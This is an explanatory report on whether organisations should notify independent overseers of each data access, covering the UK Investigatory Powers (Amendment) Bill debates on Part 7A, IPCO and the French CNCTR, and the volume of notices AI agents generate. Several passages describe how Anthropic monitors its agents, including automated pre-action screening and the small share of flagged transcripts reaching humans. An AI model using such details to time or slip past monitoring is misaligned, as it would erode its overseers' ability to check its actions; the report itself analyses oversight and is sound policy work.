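# Notifying independent overseers of every data access: volume, timing and the logs of AI systems

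## Authorisations, logs and independent overseers

An access authorisation is a recorded decision that lets a person, team or computer system obtain or examine particular data. Intelligence services, police forces, tax offices and private companies routinely make such decisions, mostly out of public sight. Many countries therefore have independent overseers, which are bodies outside the organisation with legal or agreed powers to see its records. Some proposals, including a British one to notify a commissioner of each dataset, would require an organisation to tell its overseer each time it authorises access. Critics usually object that there would be too many notices, that sending them would slow urgent work, and that nobody would read them. AI systems make the objections about volume and unread notices harder to answer, because one system can query databases and operate other software thousands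 of times during a single job.

The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) counted 18 expert bodies overseeing intelligence services in the 27 member states in 2023, up from 16 in 2017, when the union had 28 members. *Intelligence Oversight in the Age of Digitalization*, a 2024 briefing from DCAF, a Geneva centre that advises on the governance of security forces, lists what an oversight body needs: access to staff, sites and classified information; independence from politicians and from the services; the discretion to keep secrets; and the authority to investigate, including the power to compel testimony under oath. DCAF adds that overseers often lack the capacity to scrutinise digital work and get less support than the services do in keeping up with technology.

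### One request, from signature to deletion

Suppose a fraud unit in a tax office wants to search a bank's transfer records for signs of a particular scheme, and a senior official signs an authorisation that runs for six months. The document names the data, the purpose, the team and the end date, and someone has had to write down why the search is necessary. This is the best record in the chain for judging whether access was justified, but it doesn't show what the unit then did, because it was written before anyone searched the data.

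Overseers already use records like this one. *Data-driven Intelligence Oversight* (Vieth and Wetzling, 2019) quotes an account by the office of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner (IPCO), the senior judge who oversees the use of surveillance powers in the UK. Its inspectors can use the system in which staff at MI5, the domestic security service, apply to examine communications data collected in bulk. They sample applications at random and run searches, for example for the word "journalist". The applications contain the analysts' reasoning about necessity and proportionality, so the inspectors can assess it.

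When an analyst in the tax office types a query, the database adds an entry to its log, a time-ordered record of the system's events. The entry might hold the analyst's account name, the time and the search terms. The law and the system's designers determine whether it also holds a reason. In the UK, law enforcement bodies no longer have to log why their staff accessed or disclosed personal data in automated systems, according to *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)*, guidance from the ICO, the country's data protection regulator. Forbes Solicitors' *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* traces the change to section 82 of the Act, and the law firm Magrath says it took effect on 20 August 2025. An overseer who received a police force's query log could learn that an officer looked up a name at two in the morning, but might still have to ask the force why.

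The intrusion on somebody's privacy takes place when a query returns a result, but a log may well record the query more fully than the result. To see what the analyst saw, an overseer may have to access the stored data or rerun the query on a database that has since changed. Vieth and Wetzling distinguish four kinds of material that an overseer might be able to see. A right to see one of them, the log files on how staff select, transfer and delete data, does not include a right to see the others, which are raw source data, the stored data that remains after filtering, and the finished reports that go to decision-makers.

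Our analyst then copies forty rows into a spreadsheet, sends it to a colleague in the police and cites two of the transfers in a report. Vieth and Wetzling found that overseers often lack a digital trail for following data from its authorised collection to its later use, and that most have no mechanism for checking whether and how a national service shares data with foreign services.

When the retention period ends, the tax office should delete the records and log the deletion. Staff who merge datasets with different retention periods can keep some records past their limit. An overseer can only discover this by noticing that a deletion entry is missing, which requires comparing the notices of what the office has done with the dates on the authorisations.

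AI agents add a layer in the middle of this chain. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Each request an agent makes to outside software is a tool call. If the analyst gives her question to an agent, it may list the tables in the database, run a search, correct a mistake in the search, open a dozen records and write a small program to compare them. Each step can leave its own log entry, but the senior official's one signature covers them all.

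### What the overseer learns, and what it can still prevent

FRA divides oversight by stage into prior authorisation and ongoing or later oversight. A finer division is useful for the argument about notices.

Under prior approval, access may not begin until an independent body agrees. The UK applies this to interception warrants through the "double lock", under which a minister authorises the warrant and a judge must approve it before it comes into force. In the tax office case, a judge with that role would read the application before anyone had seen a transfer, and could stop the search. However, the application only describes what the unit plans to do, so the judge does not learn what it later does. Even an urgent search has to wait, because access cannot begin until the judge approves it.

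With notification, by contrast, the tax office tells the overseer that it has authorised the search, or that an analyst has run a query, and carries on without waiting. (Surveillance law also uses "notification" for telling people that the state has watched them, which is a separate matter.) How much the overseer can still prevent depends on when the notice arrives and whether the overseer may order a halt. If the notice goes out the day the authorisation is signed, nearly six months of searching remain, and the overseer could stop most of it. If it arrives after one urgent lookup, the overseer can prevent only later use of the result. The objection about urgent work is much weaker against notification than against prior approval, because the sender needs time to write the notice but never has to wait for a reply.

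In retrospective inspection, the overseer comes weeks or months later and chooses which records to read. It can learn a great deal about those cases and may be able to end a practice, have data deleted or prevent a repetition, but it cannot undo the intrusion. Vieth and Wetzling put much weight on direct access, which lets overseers log into a service's systems and retrieve what they choose. In 2019 they believed that six European bodies, including the British one, had such access. It makes random and unannounced checks possible, and they expect officials to comply more readily when they cannot know which matters an inspector will examine. That expectation is reasonable, but they offer no measurements to support it. Occasional visits may also be legally insufficient. FRA reports that Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2020 that the intelligence services' surveillance of foreign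 communications violated fundamental rights, partly because the arrangements did not ensure extensive, independent and continuous oversight.

AI companies have begun to allow something similar by agreement. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed internal data from the AI developer Anthropic over about eleven weeks in 2026 and interviewed Anthropic employees. Anthropic invited METR, supplied the data and made redactions that limited the detail METR could publish. METR was studying the pace of AI development, not auditing access to data, but the arrangement shows what an outside body can obtain without authority, DCAF's fourth requirement. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic also plans to embed outside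 evaluators with access comparable to that of its own employees.

Finally, an organisation may have to notify the overseer after it discovers an error or breach of its own. These notices are few and tend to concern the cases that matter most. The overseer can help contain the damage and open an investigation. But if an analyst in the tax office looks up her neighbour's transfers, the overseer learns of it only if somebody in the office catches her and decides that it counts as an incident.

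### What one notice stands for

The number of notices depends almost entirely on what triggers one. Suppose the invented fraud unit has 20 analysts who each run 10 queries a day, and the six months contain 125 working days. Suppose also that the unit hands every query to AI agents, and that each query takes three agents making 12 tool calls each.

| What sets off a notice | Notices in six months (invented figures) |
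|---|---|
| An authorisation | 1 |
| A query | 25,000 |
| A tool call | 900,000 |

Thirty-six tool calls for one question is an ordinary number. In June 2025 Anthropic described a research system that splits a question among several agents. When asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 share index, it found answers that a single agent had missed. According to a summary by the software company ZenML, Anthropic's engineers gave the system these rules of thumb: 3 to 10 tool calls for simple fact-finding, and two to four agents with 10 to 15 calls each for a direct comparison, or 20 to 60 calls in total. Complex research could involve more than ten agents. The system was built for general research, not for searching bank records, so these figures are only a guide to the order of magnitude.

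A supporter and an opponent of notification can both be right about the same six months if the supporter is thinking of the first row of the table and the opponent of the last. The approach in the first row also has a drawback, because the overseer would receive the same notice whether the analysts then ran ten queries or a million.

One notice per completed task would be a sensible compromise for agents, but only if someone can tell where a task begins and ends. Anthropic reports that it has no reliable way to join separate requests from its business customers' agents into sessions, so it analysed a sample of 998,481 tool calls one at a time. In Claude Code, its own programming product, it can follow a whole piece of work from start to finish. A tax office that ran its own agents could presumably do the same, but the company that supplied the model might not be able to.

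The largest documented figures for agent activity also come from Anthropic. In August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Its monitoring software analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month, or roughly one every 80 seconds for each running agent. Anthropic published these figures about itself, and they do not measure access to personal data. Much of the activity must have been writing and testing code. But the figures show how many events one organisation's agents can generate in a month, and how many an automated system can check.

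### Four ways scale can fail

Whether notification "scales" is really four separate questions, and a scheme may pass on one and fail on another.

The overseer must first be able to receive, store and understand every record. Volume looks like the smaller part of this problem. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic uses software to screen every action of its AI agents before they carry it out, so a machine can at least keep up with a billion decisions a month inside one company. An outside body would also need complete records in a form that lets it connect one entry with the next.

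An overseer can receive far more notices than people can review, as figures from the same company show. A second monitoring system at Anthropic examines what agents have already done. According to Mint, it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases a week reach a human. People see about one flagged transcript in 2,000, and a far smaller share of everything the agents do. That may be a good use of their time if the software picks the right 50, but the objection that nobody would read the notices is accurate for almost all of them. Human attention is also limited elsewhere in the company, where The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the new bottleneck.

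An overseer's response should be judged by whether it can act on what it finds in time to make a difference. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic judges its own monitoring partly by latency, the delay before a check takes place, along with coverage and the rate at which it escalates cases. For an outside overseer, the delay could be decisive. In early 2026, the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and even the 99.9th percentile was around 45 minutes. An official who reads a notice the next morning will nearly always find that the agent has finished, but can still stop the result from going any further if the law gives them that power.

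Opponents of notification tend to care most about the burden on the sender, which depends on whether a person has to do anything. Copying an existing log entry to an overseer takes none of an analyst's time. If each of the 25,000 queries in the invented example needed two minutes of written explanation, the unit would spend about 830 hours on it, or roughly a week's work for every analyst. An agent could explain each of its 900,000 tool calls with very little effort from anyone, but the overseer would then have to decide how much the explanations were worth.

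Requiring approval before every tool call would give overseers the best chance to respond, but it would also take the most work. Users of AI agents seem to have reached the same conclusion. Anthropic estimated that a human was involved in some form in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, and one of its two explanations is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. The company argues that good oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters. Anthropic sells agents and so has an interest in that view, but an outside overseer faces the same growing number of steps with fewer staff, and sees events later.

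## The British proposal to notify a commissioner of each dataset

In late 2023 and early 2024 the UK Parliament debated whether the intelligence services should tell the Investigatory Powers Commissioner each time they added a dataset to a category that a judge had already approved. One notice would have covered a whole dataset, however many searches the services then ran on it. The Government nevertheless called the duty onerous, and Parliament did not adopt it. Peers also argued over how quickly a service should report an urgent authorisation, where the problem was speed rather than volume.

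### How Part 7A works

In UK law, a bulk personal dataset is a set of personal data mostly about people who are of no interest to the intelligence services. Under Part 7 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a service needed a warrant to keep or examine one. Both a minister and a judicial commissioner (one of the senior judges who work with the Commissioner) had to approve the warrant, a requirement known as the double lock. The warrant lasted six months.

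These rules applied even to data that anyone could download. Lord Sharpe of Epsom, the Home Office minister who took the 2023 Bill through the House of Lords, said they made the services less agile. His reasons appear in Parallel Parliament's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill [HL] Debate* (2023), a transcript on a website that republishes parliamentary debates. He said that since 2016 the amount of publicly available data had grown enormously, that commercial tools had made it easier to analyse, and that the services needed vast quantities of it to train machine-learning models. He thought the old safeguards had held the services back compared with companies, universities and the country's adversaries.

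The Bill therefore created Part 7A, a lighter regime for datasets in which people have a low or no reasonable expectation of privacy. Under section 226A, an official applying this test must consider all the circumstances and pay particular attention to a non-exhaustive list of factors, including how far people have published the data themselves or agreed to its publication, whether it is widely known about, and whether others already use it in public. Sharpe told peers that officials should also consider what the service plans to do with the data, where relevant.

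Sharpe's examples of datasets that pass easily were the passenger list of the Titanic, the register of companies that anyone can search online, and the emails of Enron, an American company that collapsed in scandal. The emails were sensitive at first, but researchers have used them for almost 20 years. Lord Fox, a Liberal Democrat, offered harder cases in the committee debate of December 2023, which Parallel Parliament's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill [HL]* reproduces. These included the database of 30 billion facial images that the company Clearview AI had collected from social media, and a collection of every public Facebook post, which would reveal the religion, health and sexual orientation of many people. Sharpe had said at the earlier debate that public availability alone would not be enough, particularly for hacked or leaked data.

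Suppose a service wants to keep a large archive of news articles. Under section 226B, someone senior must grant an individual authorisation after deciding that keeping and examining the archive is necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner must normally approve that decision before it takes effect. But if a commissioner has already approved a category such as "published news articles" under section 226BA, the service can authorise the archive without further approval from a commissioner.

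The approved description is called a category authorisation. Sharpe described it as permission to depart from the normal rule on prior approval for datasets that match the description. The name is misleading, because a category authorisation doesn't allow anyone to hold data. The description can refer to what the datasets contain or how the service will use them. The authorisation expires after 12 months, and a judicial commissioner must approve any renewal.

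In urgent cases the head of a service can authorise a dataset first and obtain the judge's decision afterwards, within the three working days set by section 226BC.

| Route under Part 7A | What a judicial commissioner approves | When the Commissioner's office can learn of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Individual authorisation outside any category | The decision on that dataset, before it takes effect | Before the service uses it |
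| Individual authorisation within a category | The category's description, before the service relies on it | At an inspection |
| Urgent individual authorisation | The decision on that dataset, within three working days | When the service notifies a judicial commissioner |

If analysts later find that part of a dataset is more sensitive than the service thought, section 226D requires the head of the service to stop work on that part as soon as reasonably practicable. The service must remove that part and either delete it or seek a full Part 7 warrant. Section 226DA also requires each service to send the Secretary of State an annual report on the datasets it has kept and examined.

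Sharpe assured the committee that a form of prior judicial approval would apply to every authorisation, but in urgent cases the judge decides afterwards. For datasets within a category, the judge approves only a description of the category in advance, without yet knowing which datasets the service will put in it. The dispute over notification was about these datasets, shown in the middle row of the table.

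### Lord West's amendment

Lord West of Spithead, a Labour peer, proposed the notices on behalf of the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), the group of MPs and peers that oversees the services for Parliament. His one-sentence text, in UK Parliament's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill [HL]*, would require the head of a service, or someone acting for them, to notify the Commissioner "as soon as is reasonably practical" after deciding to include a dataset within a category. He proposed it as Amendment 13 in committee in December 2023 and returned to the idea with Amendment 6 at the report stage in January 2024.

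West worried about mission creep. A service might add datasets that fitted a category less and less well, and it alone would be responsible for noticing. In a category for published professional directories, for example, a service might add a directory of engineers, then a list of trade union officials from the union's website, then a membership list that someone had posted online without permission. Each dataset would look something like the one before it, and no judge would see any of them. West said that the services could use such datasets for up to a year before the category came up for renewal. He praised the services warmly, but thought that no law should depend on the goodwill of the people whose powers it limits.

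At report stage, according to Parallel Parliament, West said that a service could comply by sending a "one-line email" with the dataset's name and description. This was his account of how the duty would work, as the sentence he had tabled in committee did not specify what the notice had to contain. A commissioner might well have asked for more than one line.

He also described the notices as real-time oversight, a slight overstatement. The amendment would have given the Commissioner information within days, but no deadline for reading it and no new power to halt the use of a dataset. West expected the Commissioner's office to look for worrying trends and follow them up during its usual inspections, which could have been much later.

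### Inspections and renewal

Sharpe replied in committee that the Commissioner's inspectors would see the additions anyway, because they could examine each individual authorisation during their regular inspections throughout the life of the category. The draft code of practice for Part 7A required the services to keep the relevant records. The Commissioner was entitled to enter any location and use any document or information system needed for an inspection, and the services had a legal duty to help. At the end of 12 months, a judge would decide whether to renew the category.

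This is a good answer to the claim that nobody would know for a year. An inspector who visited in the fourth month could ask for a list of everything the service had added and read the reasons for each decision, and would learn far more than from a one-line email. But Sharpe called the inspections regular without saying how often they took place, so peers could not tell whether a notice would inform the Commissioner a few weeks sooner or most of a year sooner.

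Renewal is a weaker safeguard against badly chosen datasets. By then a service may have searched one for months, and the judge mainly considers whether the category should continue. A judge who asked for the list of additions could discover the mistake but could not undo the searches.

Fox told the committee about problems under the existing system. In its report covering 2020–21, the Commissioner's office found that the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) had kept bulk personal datasets in error and without a warrant. It also found serious gaps in MI6's ability to monitor and audit the systems staff used to search such datasets. The services made 29 errors involving bulk personal datasets, which Fox said was the second-highest total for any investigatory power.

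Sharpe could point out that the Commissioner's office had reported the problems, and West that some datasets had already been in the wrong place for a time. But West's notices would probably not have revealed the most serious of these failures. A service sends a notice after it decides to add a dataset to a category. If staff keep a dataset without authorisation, there is no decision and so no notice. A list of datasets would also not show that an officer had looked somebody up without a reason. An inspector can find both kinds of failure by searching the service's systems, if the service records what its staff do.

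The notices would have been most useful for the problem West described, in which a service openly puts a dataset in the wrong category. Inspectors would also have known from the notices where to look before they arrived.

### Agility and low intrusion

Sharpe told peers that the Government wanted Part 7A to give the services operational agility, and that a dataset-by-dataset approach would be more onerous than the existing one. Lord Carlile, an independent peer who supported the Bill, had warned more generally that needless amendments could create a bureaucratic labyrinth. The concern is reasonable, since Parliament was creating the regime to remove paperwork. If a service had to wait for the Commissioner before using each dataset, it would lose much of what Part 7A offered.

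West's amendment, however, would not have made the service wait. The service would have made its decision, begun using the data and sent the notice afterwards, so the only effect on its agility would have been the time someone spent writing the notice.

The Government had a stronger argument about intrusion. Sharpe argued that the safeguards in Part 7A should reflect how little the data intruded on anyone's privacy. On this view, reporting the Titanic's passenger list to a senior judge would be a poor use of officials' time. West answered that he had already allowed for this by asking for notification instead of approval.

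Another problem with Sharpe's argument is that it assumes the service has classified the dataset correctly. An official decides at the start of the process that a dataset is low intrusion, and West wanted someone outside the service to be able to question that decision. A notice about the passenger list would be of almost no use, but one about a collection of faces from social media that had been filed in a category for public web pages could be very useful. Unless the service itself decides which notices are useful, the Commissioner has to receive them all.

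A brief description might not be enough to tell datasets apart. "Public video archive, 2015–2023" could refer to broadcasts of council meetings or to millions of people's home videos. The quality of the description therefore matters more than its length, but the committee-stage text did not regulate quality.

### The comparison with class warrants

Under Part 7 the services can also obtain a class warrant, which covers datasets of a certain kind. Sharpe told the committee that the services did not notify the Commissioner's office when they added a dataset to a class warrant, and that inspectors reviewed the additions later. Part 7A covers data with a lower expectation of privacy, so he thought it would be inappropriate to restrict that data more than Part 7 data.

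West replied at report stage that the services could add datasets to a category without outside approval under Part 7A but not under Part 7. This is hard to reconcile with Sharpe's account. If a service can add a dataset to a class warrant and leave the inspectors to find it later, it already has something very like the power that West called new.

Two differences would have supported West better. A minister and a judge must both approve a class warrant, whereas ministers have no role in Part 7A authorisations. Part 7 warrants had also come up for renewal every six months, which the same Bill extended to 12, so the precedent Sharpe relied on came from a system in which somebody outside the service had looked at each warrant twice as often.

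Sharpe's comparison shows that a notice duty for Part 7A alone would have been inconsistent, but not that the duty was a bad idea. Parliament could have removed the inconsistency by applying the duty to class warrants as well. The duty would then have covered the more sensitive datasets, for which notices would be more useful, but this would have been a larger change than the ISC was seeking.

### Who would have done the work

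Notification would have added little work for the services. Someone must already authorise each dataset and consider why it is necessary and proportionate, and the draft code requires the service to keep records. Copying the name and a description into an email would add a few minutes. West pointed out that the Government was also proposing a separate annual report for the ISC, which would take much longer to write.

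A service would still have needed a reliable procedure for sending each email over a secure system and correcting it if staff had described the dataset badly. Forgetting an email would have breached the Act, even if the underlying decision was sound. This would have been a burden, though a modest one for organisations that handle warrants every day.

The Commissioner's staff would have had to compare each description with the approved category, ask questions when the two did not match, and keep a list that inspectors could use. If they had filed the emails unread, the service would have met its duty to notify, but nobody would have been any safer. The notifications could even have done harm, because a service that later faced criticism over a dataset might have said that the Commissioner had known about it for months and had not objected.

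The size of that burden depends on how many datasets the services add. Fox told the committee that the services had sought and obtained 177 warrants for bulk personal datasets in 2021, and that it was unclear how many would have qualified for Part 7A. If the services made 177 additions to categories in a year, the Commissioner would receive three or four notices a week. This is only a rough guide, because a class warrant can cover several datasets and a lighter regime might encourage the services to collect more. These figures don't suggest an overwhelming number of notices, though how many a given staff can review is a separate calculation.

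Fox's Amendment 11 would have required the services' annual reports to state how many Part 7A authorisations they had sought and granted. Sharpe answered that the Secretary of State could already demand such information, perhaps in more detail and more often than once a year. He added that a specific reporting requirement, if desirable, belonged in a code of practice, and that the draft code already contained some relevant details. He did not estimate how many existing datasets would qualify, so peers had no good way to test either West's assurance that the burden was trivial or the Government's view that it was onerous.

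### The first three days of an urgent case

An urgent authorisation under Part 7A takes effect before a judicial commissioner has seen it. Sharpe explained that it lasts five working days, and that the commissioner must decide within three whether to approve it and it ends if the commissioner refuses. The draft code allowed services to use an urgent authorisation when there was a threat to life, a risk of serious harm, or an urgent opportunity to gather intelligence or advance an investigation. Sharpe expected such cases to be rare.

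If a service authorised a dataset on a Friday evening, a judge with three working days to decide might not do so until the following Wednesday. Over Easter, with public holidays on either side of the weekend, a decision the service made on Thursday evening could stand for a full week.

Fox thought that AI had made this delay more serious. An analyst in 2016 might have needed days to learn much from a large dataset, but a trained AI model could produce answers in minutes or perhaps hours. By the time a judge ruled that the service should never have had the data, the service might have learned everything it wanted. In committee, he proposed that services notify a judicial commissioner immediately. He later accepted that this was unreasonable, and at report stage he asked for notice "as soon as possible and in any event within 24 hours", in the words of UK Parliament's *Investigatory Powers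 (Amendment) Bill [HL]* (2024). A companion amendment would have applied the same limit to urgent warrants under Part 7B, which covers datasets that a service examines on another organisation's systems.

A service that used the urgent route already had to tell a judicial commissioner. Fox wanted only to set a deadline for doing so, whereas West wanted a new kind of notice. This made the objection about cost easy for Fox to answer. He said that since the service had to report the authorisation anyway, reporting it a day or two earlier would cost nothing extra.

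Baroness Manningham-Buller, a former head of MI5, objected that urgent cases nearly always arose at night or at weekends, when lives were at stake and the opportunity to act was brief. The Commissioner's office was closed at weekends. Fox replied that officials working on a Saturday could report that day, and that his amendment left the judge's own deadline unchanged. He assumed that judges would have some kind of duty roster.

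He was right about the sender, but his answer shows that the amendment might have achieved little by itself. A notice that arrives on Saturday but isn't read until Monday gives the judge little more than one sent on Monday morning. The 24-hour limit would have made most difference on ordinary weekdays, or if the Commissioner had also paid for weekend cover. Weekend cover would have moved the burden from the services to the overseer, and neither Fox nor Sharpe said what it would cost.

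Sharpe doubted that services could always complete the paperwork within 24 hours in an emergency. That may be true of the full explanation a judge needs to reach a decision, but it is less convincing about a message that merely reports the authorisation, which was all that Fox's explanatory statement described. The service could have sent that message first and the full papers later. Sharpe also argued that the services had every reason to be prompt, because a late notice would leave the judge too little time and the authorisation might lapse. That is a good reason to report before the third day, but not necessarily on the first.

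The Government's best argument was consistency. Manningham-Buller pointed out that a service has the same three days when it plants a microphone in a house or intercepts someone's communications. A stricter deadline would be strange for data in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. Sharpe warned that different deadlines could confuse staff in the middle of an operation. Fox answered that the Bill dealt with new technology, and that if other deadlines were out of date, Parliament should perhaps look at those too.

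Fox's reply has some merit, but his reasoning supports a shorter deadline for bulk data in general, and he had proposed one only for the new regimes in the Bill. A microphone picks up information only as people speak, so each day of delay adds about as much intrusion as the last, whereas a dataset is complete on the day it arrives and software can search all of it in the first hour. This is equally true of the more private datasets under Part 7.

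His argument about speed also applies to notice after 24 hours. If AI can extract the answers in minutes, that notice would come too late to prevent it, as would notice after three days. Only prior approval would prevent the first search. Fox had acknowledged in committee that even immediate notice would narrow the gap without closing it. Earlier notice could still limit further searches, copying and sharing with other organisations.

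How much that matters depends on what a service may do with information it has already learned. In committee, Fox had tabled an amendment that would have required services to forget such information, mainly to make the Minister admit that they couldn't. Manningham-Buller said at report stage that when a judge refuses a warrant, the service destroys the material. She accepted that some people would remember what they had read, but said they could not use it in any way. Sharpe had been less categorical in committee, rejecting any suggestion that a service should ignore actionable intelligence it had found while believing it was acting lawfully under Part 7A. The two were not discussing exactly the same situation, but a service that may act on such intelligence still benefits from it after a refusal.

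### The votes and the final Act

Fox pressed his amendment to a vote on 23 January 2024 and lost by 201 to 227. Parallel Parliament's *All 10 contributions to the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* gives the party figures. Labour peers cast 119 of the votes in favour and Liberal Democrats 61, while 185 Conservatives voted against. Independent crossbench peers voted 15 in favour and 32 against, which accounted for 17 of the majority of 26.

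The House of Lords never voted on West's amendment, so it never formally decided whether the Commissioner should be told about each dataset. West had not moved the amendment in committee, and UK Parliament's *Investigatory Powers Amendment Bill to undergo further Lords scrutiny* lists the vote on Fox's amendment as the only one at report stage.

The Government made a concession on annual reports. West had wanted the services to send the ISC and the Commissioner the same report that they sent to the Secretary of State. Sharpe objected that it would almost certainly contain details of live operations, which are outside the ISC's remit. He proposed instead that the Secretary of State give the ISC a separate report on the category authorisations granted and renewed in each period, which is now section 226DB. West complained that the Government's version was less specific, left out individual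 authorisations and did not include the Commissioner. In the House of Commons, the ISC's chairman, Sir Julian Lewis, recalled West's attempt to secure independent parliamentary and judicial scrutiny of the annual reports (*Investigatory Powers Amendment Bill*).

Section 226DB is a poor substitute for prompt notice. The first report can cover up to two years from the date Part 7A came fully into force, and the Secretary of State need only send it as soon as reasonably practicable after that period. Later reports cover no more than a year each. The ISC will learn about the categories that judges have approved, but the section does not require a list of the datasets the services have put in them.

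The Bill became law on 25 April 2024, according to Westminster Brief's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024*, without a duty to notify the Commissioner of each addition. Inspectors therefore depend heavily on the records that the services keep. Sharpe had said in the debates that the duty to keep those records came from a code of practice. West distrusted relying on a code, because a later government could weaken it more easily than an Act. The Lords debated codes under the 2016 Act again in May 2025, when they considered the regulations described in Westminster Brief's *Investigatory Powers (Codes of Practice, Review of Notices and Technical Advisory Board)* (2025). The ease of changing a code could also help supporters of notification. Sharpe had said that a code was the right place for any specific reporting requirement that proved desirable, and on that reasoning a future government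 could introduce West's one-line email without a new Act.

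## Laws that already send every case to an outside body

The office that would have received perhaps three or four of Lord West's notices a week already decides nearly 900 requests for phone and internet records every day, including weekends. France's overseer gives an opinion on every request to use a surveillance technique, and EU law requires police to notify two authorities each time they use live facial recognition. British agencies must notify a judge whenever they authorise an informant to commit a crime. Australian agencies instead keep records of their surveillance warrants for inspectors to read later, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Oversight and accountability*.

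### Phone and internet records in the UK

Communications data shows who contacted whom, when, where and how, but not what they said. Suppose a detective wants to know who was using a phone number that sent threats. In her application, she names the data and the dates, explains why she needs them and why the intrusion is proportionate, and considers whose privacy she might invade by accident. An official at IPCO, known as an Authorising Individual, then approves the application, returns it for more work or rejects it. The phone company should release the records only after approval. This is prior approval by an official rather than a judge.

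IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) records 329,098 applications in 2024, up from 226,383 in 2020. The report's text gives the growth as 31.5%, but the figures in its table give 45%. IPCO does not see every request in advance, because intelligence services can obtain data for national security without going through it and urgent cases have a separate route. Public authorities reported 345,567 authorisations of all kinds in 2024, while IPCO approved 291,345. The two counts come from different records, but they suggest that IPCO approves more than four in five authorisations.

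One application can ask for several items of data. In 2024, authorities other than the intelligence services obtained about 1.4 million items, or roughly four per authorisation. If the law had required a separate form for each item, the office would have had more than a million forms to read.

The Commissioner sets three response times, and the applicant chooses which to request. The most urgent applications should get an answer within six working hours, the next group by the end of the next working day, and routine ones by the end of the sixth working day. These are targets, and figures for actual decision times are missing. The urgent group grew from less than an eighth of applications in 2019 to a quarter in April 2024, which delayed the routine work. Inspectors found that some authorities were misusing the grading, and after IPCO raised the matter with the police, the urgent share fell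 to 18% by November.

The number of Authorising Individuals is also missing. IPCO spent £15.3 million in the financial year 2024/25, including the cost of its judges and inspectors. Each decision on communications data must have cost less than about £48, which is what it would have cost if all of that money had gone on those decisions. The budget for 2025/26 was about 4% smaller, while IPCO expected applications to rise by another 8 or 9%. IPCO warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections, or longer waits for the police.

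Judges see only a few of the most sensitive requests. A judicial commissioner must approve any attempt to identify a journalist's source through communications data. This happened 11 times in 2024 according to the report's text, or 13 times according to a table. In one case, police wanted to trace an anonymous caller who had told a journalist where to find an explosive device. The caller might have been a criminal giving a warning, but IPCO decided to treat them as a source, and a judge approved the request.

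IPCO published its next annual report in late October 2026. EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026) reports that Security Minister Dan Jarvis cited more than 350,000 authorisations for targeted data in 2025, but adds that IPCO lists its counts separately. A 2025 total counted on the same basis as the 329,098 applications is missing.

### An opinion on every request in France

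In France the prime minister authorises surveillance by the intelligence services. The prime minister must first consult the Commission nationale de contrôle des techniques de renseignement (CNCTR) about each request, according to a record of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. Most of the commission's nine members are judges or members of parliament. The commission also inspects the services afterwards, on paper and on site.

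France's Internal Security Code requires each request to state the technique, the service that wants to use it, the purpose, the reasons, the duration, and the people, places or vehicles concerned. One member of the commission can answer alone within 24 hours. If the case goes to a panel, the limit is 72 hours. When the commission misses its deadline, the law treats its opinion as given, and the prime minister may decide. A backlog at the commission therefore cannot hold up an operation, but it could allow one to begin without any scrutiny.

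An unfavourable opinion did not originally bind the prime minister. FRA (2017) found that no prime minister had overruled one since the commission began work in October 2015. According to FRA's 2023 update, parliament strengthened the opinions after rulings by the EU's Court of Justice and the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. If the prime minister now authorises surveillance against the commission's advice, the Conseil d'État has 24 hours to rule, and the service must normally wait for its decision.

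The commission gave more than 73,000 opinions in 2018, or 200 a day, according to about:intel, a website on European intelligence policy. This report does not have the commission's latest yearly total or the size of its staff. The Sénat (2026), the upper house, gives figures for two techniques in 2024. The commission gave 14,316 opinions on telephone interception and 5,715 on collecting data from computers, up from 2,418 in 2020 for the latter. These figures count requests, and the services do not necessarily carry out every one. Several opinions can also concern the same person. About 24,300 people were under surveillance, according to Theatrum Belli's *La transformation du renseignement face aux ruptures du monde*, a summary of a parliamentary report.

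A commission that answers 200 requests a day may struggle to keep track of what it has already approved. about:intel points out that a commission judging whether a new measure is necessary should consider the measures already in force against the same target and whether the service has used them. The site recommends tagging data in the services' systems so that an overseer can trace a report back to the authorisation that led to it. French law already gives the commission an early say in how the services tag their data.

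For one technique, the commission sees evidence of results as well as the service's reasons. French services may run software over communications traffic to find patterns that suggest a terrorist threat. The commission gives its opinion on the software and its settings, is told of every change, and has permanent access to the processing and its results. FRA reported that the first authorisation lasted two months, and that a service seeking renewal had to say how many relevant targets the software had found and how useful they were. The commission can spot a bad idea much more easily at renewal than in the original request, when it has only the service's prediction.

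### Live facial recognition under the EU AI Act

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with narrow exceptions. In practice, this technology mostly consists of cameras that compare the faces of people walking past with a watchlist. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find a suspect in one of the serious crimes the Act lists. The exceptions apply only in countries that have passed a law permitting such use.

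A court or an independent administrative authority must approve each use in advance, and the police must notify both the market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act, and the national data protection authority of each use. In some countries these may be the same body, because the Act lets governments make data protection authorities responsible for enforcing its rules on police biometrics.

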